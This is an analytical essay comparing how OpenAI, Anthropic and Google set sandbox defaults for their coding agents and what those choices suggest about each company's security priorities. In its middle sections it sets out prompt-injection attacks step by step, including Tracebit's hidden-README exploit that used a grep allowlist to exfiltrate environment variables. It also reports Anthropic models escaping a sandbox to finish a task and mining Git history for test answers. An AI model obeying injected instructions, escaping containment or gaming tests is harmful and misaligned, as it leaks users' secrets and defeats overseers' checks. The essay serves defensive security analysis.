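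Fouad Matin, who worked on Codex CLI at OpenAI, ranked the dangers in *Safety and security for code-executing agents* (2025), a conference talk he gave two months after the launch. He put prompt injection and data theft "probably number one in our priority queue", followed by mistakes, such as installing a malicious package, and then attempts to escape the sandbox.

In one of Matin's examples, a developer asks the agent to fix a problem described in a GitHub issue. A stranger has added a line to the issue telling the agent to send the project's latest commit to an unrelated website. Training can teach the model to ignore such instructions, but Matin argued that the system should block the connection even if the model attempts it.

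OpenAI's rules for its own staff fit this ranking. They stop Codex from contacting `pastebin.com`, a site where anyone can post text. This closes off an easy way to leak code, but makes little sense as protection against accidents.

The best evidence of OpenAI's priorities is that it gave up its goal of avoiding administrator rights on Windows because Wiesen considered the first sandbox's "advisory" network limits too risky. That sandbox already restricted where commands could write, so OpenAI could have kept it if it had worried only about stray deletions. Wiesen was thinking of harmless programs as well as malicious code, so theft wasn't the only concern.

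### Anthropic's reasons

In its article on containment, Anthropic divides the risks into three categories:

- User misuse covers both malice and carelessness, from running a destructive command without understanding it to asking the agent to bypass an annoying check.
- Model misbehaviour is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic doesn't expect better models to remove this risk, because they make fewer mistakes but are also better at getting around restrictions. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's Git history for the answers to a coding test.
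- External attackers can use prompt injection, or attack the software around the model, such as the proxy.

Anthropic also separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A sandbox limits the damage, whichever of the three risks causes it.

Claude Code nevertheless launched with what Anthropic calls "the simplest possible defense", which allowed reading and required the user's approval for everything else. Anthropic reasoned that the average user was a developer who could read shell commands, knew that `rm -rf` deletes a whole folder, and already ran `npm install` on strangers' code several times a week. The last point is weak support because it shows that developers accept this risk, not that they can judge it.

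Anthropic built the sandbox in response to approval fatigue, which appeared within weeks. The company's stated principle is now to set limits in the environment first and steer the model second. Auto mode is meant to help where environmental limits aren't available, and Anthropic describes it as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

Claude Code's defaults don't follow that principle. A new user on a Mac gets auto mode without the sandbox, even though the sandbox needs no installation there. Anthropic's article discusses the sandbox at length but doesn't mention that users have to turn it on.

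### Why Claude Cowork got a virtual machine

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Suppose Cowork wants to run this command:

```bash
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

A developer can check whether a command that deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders does what they want, but Anthropic doesn't think an office worker should have to. The company concluded that if the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, the boundary should be absolute and always on.

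The first version of Cowork therefore ran in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had selected and a `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. The agent ran inside it, so no outside program could grant the agent an exception.

This protection prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer administrators only event logs to retrieve afterwards. Anthropic also had to compromise on isolation by moving the agent outside the virtual machine so that a failed startup wouldn't disable the whole product, although commands still run inside. It moved local MCP servers out as well, partly because some need to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer.

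Anthropic says it treats the two products differently because isolation should match the user's ability to supervise the agent. In its view, a design fails if it creates too much friction for experts or puts too much trust in people who can't judge commands. This is a good reason to give office workers a stronger boundary than developers, but not to give developers none, because knowing how to read a command doesn't help someone who has stopped looking at the prompts.

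The argument weakened further when auto mode became the default, because a developer's skill at reading shell commands matters little if they no longer see most commands beforehand.

### Google's reasons

Google has published less about its reasoning. Its clearest statement came in July 2025, after the security company Tracebit found a way to make Gemini CLI run hidden commands. According to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*, Google said its security model centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". It said Gemini CLI supports Docker, Podman and Seatbelt, and shows a red warning throughout the session to anyone who chooses not to use them.

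Tracebit noted that Gemini CLI runs without a sandbox by default, so "chose" doesn't describe users who have never heard of the feature. But the warning means Google wasn't hiding the lack of protection.

Google's sandboxing guide lists four benefits: preventing "accidental system damage or data loss", limiting file access to the project, giving people the same environment on different systems (which isn't a security benefit), and reducing the risk from untrusted code.

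Google also defends against outside attackers in parts of Gemini CLI that don't depend on the sandbox. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it used to trust the workspace automatically and load the workspace's configuration and environment variables. This was dangerous for a service that automatically reviews code from strangers, because a malicious contribution could include its own configuration. Google tightened this behaviour and warned that the change might break existing workflows, according to an advisory republished by the security company Mondoo.

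### Does a default sandbox show distrust of approval prompts?

OpenAI seems to have reduced Codex's approval prompts to save people's attention for the requests that matter, rather than because it distrusted their answers. Distrust is a plausible explanation, since OpenAI promotes the sandbox as a solution to approval fatigue, and Matin said that nobody wants to sit there clicking "approve". But Matin also called human control one of the strongest protections available. At launch, Codex on a Mac had a sandbox and still asked before every command, so the sandbox began as a second layer of protection behind the prompts, which OpenAI reduced only later.

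Anthropic is the stronger counterexample to the idea that distrust of approval prompts explains why a company turns its sandbox on. It has published more evidence against these prompts than OpenAI or Google, yet its sandbox is off by default. Distrust of prompts can lead to different designs. OpenAI replaced routine prompts with limits that the operating system enforces, and Anthropic replaced them with a second model.

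Macs are the best place to test other explanations for Anthropic's choice of default, because the sandbox needs no setup there and macOS isn't missing any feature that would explain the choice.

Windows does have such a gap, though it is shrinking. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running AI models, already uses Microsoft's MXC as its Windows sandbox. Anthropic had good reason not to depend on MXC while it was an early preview, but OpenAI had already built its own Windows sandbox.

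Speed is also an unlikely reason. Unsloth reports that sandboxing adds about 110 milliseconds to each call on a Mac, so a task with thirty commands would take about three seconds longer, which few people would notice while waiting for an agent to finish.

Product age explains a little more of the difference. Willison found the Mac sandbox in Codex at launch, so OpenAI never had to impose one on existing Mac users. Anthropic added its sandbox about eight months after Claude Code's release, when turning it on for everyone could have broken working projects. But Anthropic has since changed a more visible default by moving most interactive sessions to auto mode. Age doesn't explain Google's choice, because Gemini CLI was the newest of the three and had an optional sandbox from the start.

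Compatibility is the best rival explanation. Anthropic lists Docker and most database drivers among the ordinary tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. It also says that Jest, a popular JavaScript test runner, can hang because it uses a file-watching tool that doesn't work there, and that commands that copy text to the clipboard can fail.

A new user could run into one of these problems within an hour and blame Claude Code. Auto mode is much less disruptive, since Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

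Codex's sandbox must cause many similar problems, since it blocks the network completely by default, but OpenAI turned it on anyway. The companies therefore seem to differ in how much priority they give to avoiding this inconvenience. That doesn't mean that Anthropic trusts approval prompts more or worries less about attackers.

### Does an open network show more concern about accidents than theft?

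Gemini CLI's default Mac profile, `permissive-open`, restricts file writes but not network access, so it does little to prevent data theft. That fits the first benefit on Google's list, preventing "data loss", which most naturally means losing files rather than leaking them.

Tracebit's attack shows what this profile leaves out. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker hid instructions for the model inside a long software licence in a project's README, where few people would read them.
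2. The developer asked Gemini CLI about the project. They had told it to always allow `grep`, a harmless command for searching text.
3. The model followed the hidden instructions and requested a command that began with `grep`. After a long run of spaces and a semicolon came `env`, which lists environment variables, and `curl`, which sent them to the attacker.
4. Gemini CLI checked only the beginning of the command against the developer's list, so it ran everything without asking. The spaces kept the rest from appearing on the screen.

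Google fixed the flaws with version 0.1.14, released on 25 July 2025. From that version on, Gemini CLI asked permission for every command in such a request.

Judging by Google's description of the default Mac profile two months later, it wouldn't have stopped this attack. Sending environment variables to a website requires a network connection but no writing outside the project. A developer who followed Google's advice and turned on Seatbelt with the standard settings would still have lost any secrets in those variables. A container would have limited the loss to the variables inside it, although those can include the Gemini API key.

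Gemini CLI's sandbox profile mainly prevents accidents, but that doesn't show that Google cares less about theft. Google also defended against attackers by fixing the flaw in its approval system and later tightening the rules on which folders Gemini CLI trusts.

Compatibility also explains the open network well, since developers expect `npm install` to work. Google could have included a proxy that allowed connections only to its model, but then users would have had to allow the npm registry, GitHub and any other hosts their projects needed. Instead, it offers `proxied` profiles for people willing to do that work.

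Sandbox defaults don't always reflect what a company worries about. In Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` mode normally allows connections to any host, even with the sandbox on. Yet Anthropic warns in its sandboxing guide that without network limits, a compromised agent could steal SSH keys. It also offers a setting that removes the file limits and keeps the network ones, for people whose main concern is where commands connect. `bypassPermissions` mode probably leaves the network open because people choose it to avoid interruptions, not because Anthropic is unconcerned about theft during unattended work.

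It is safer to infer from Codex's closed network that OpenAI worries about theft, because Matin and Wiesen both name theft as a reason. But a closed network also prevents some accidents, such as deleting branches on a remote server.

### Does the choice of containers show a priority on existing infrastructure?

Google tells users that the best sandboxing method depends partly on their "preferred container solution", and much of its guide explains how to fit the sandbox to systems they already have. A team can use its own container image, and Google's example is stored in Artifact Registry, its cloud service for such images. Users can also pass extra options to Docker or Podman, for instance to avoid a conflict with SELinux, a Linux security system.

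Google's current customers fit this explanation too. When Google ended access through individual accounts, it promised that licensed organisations would keep access to its latest models, according to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026). Organisations are more likely than individuals to have standard images and rules about container software.

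However, that change came too late to have caused the choice. Gemini CLI already supported Docker and Podman in 2025, when people could still sign in with a personal Google account.

A simpler explanation is that containers saved Google work. Docker runs on macOS, Linux and Windows, so one method could cover all three, whereas OpenAI had to build a different sandbox for each. This explains Google's support for Docker well, but Google didn't need Podman or LXC to cover the same systems. It more likely added those for particular users who already had them.

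Gemini CLI's LXC support may not reflect a priority of Google's. Google recommends LXC for Snapcraft and Rockcraft, two packaging tools from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. Because Gemini CLI is open source, an outside developer who needed those tools may have contributed the feature. Google would still have had to accept it, but that is weaker evidence of a priority than planning and building it.

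Gemini CLI's reliance on containers on Linux also helps explain why its sandbox is off by default. If the sandbox were on, Gemini CLI would either refuse to run commands on machines without container software or run them unprotected. This doesn't explain the default on Macs, where Gemini CLI could use Seatbelt without extra software.

### Can a default reveal what a company fears?

A sceptic could reject all three inferences because companies set defaults for the users they hope to keep, and users may abandon a product that fails during its first task. Two companies could fear the same attacks and still choose opposite defaults because they expect different users. Claude Code and Claude Cowork show that defaults can differ for this reason even within one company.

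The objection is largely right about the decision to leave a sandbox off. Anthropic advises setting limits in the environment first, and Google said that sandboxing was the centre of its security model. If their defaults had followed from those statements, Claude Code and Gemini CLI would both have their sandboxes on for Mac users. It is more likely that the companies compromised for convenience than that they secretly lacked concern.

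Stated reasons can't settle every case, because companies publish them partly to promote their products. Some also come after the decision, as Wiesen's article did, and an account of a design can leave out schedules, staffing and rejected arguments.

A stated reason is more convincing when the company accepted drawbacks to act on it. OpenAI accepted an administrator prompt and a complicated setup to enforce network limits on Windows. Anthropic accepted slow startups and unhappy security teams to protect Cowork's users. Google risked breaking customers' automated workflows to stop hostile repositories from loading their own settings. The objection is much weaker in these cases, because convenience would have led to the opposite choice.

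OpenAI's internal settings show that a configuration can be misleading without this context. Its staff have to keep Codex in the sandbox, but the published example makes the whole `~/development` folder writable and allows connections to local servers. It also lets Codex run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as viewing GitHub pull requests. OpenAI probably chose these settings because its developers often work on several projects at once and got tired of approving the same requests. An outsider who saw only the settings might instead think OpenAI didn't mind if an agent working on one project damaged another.
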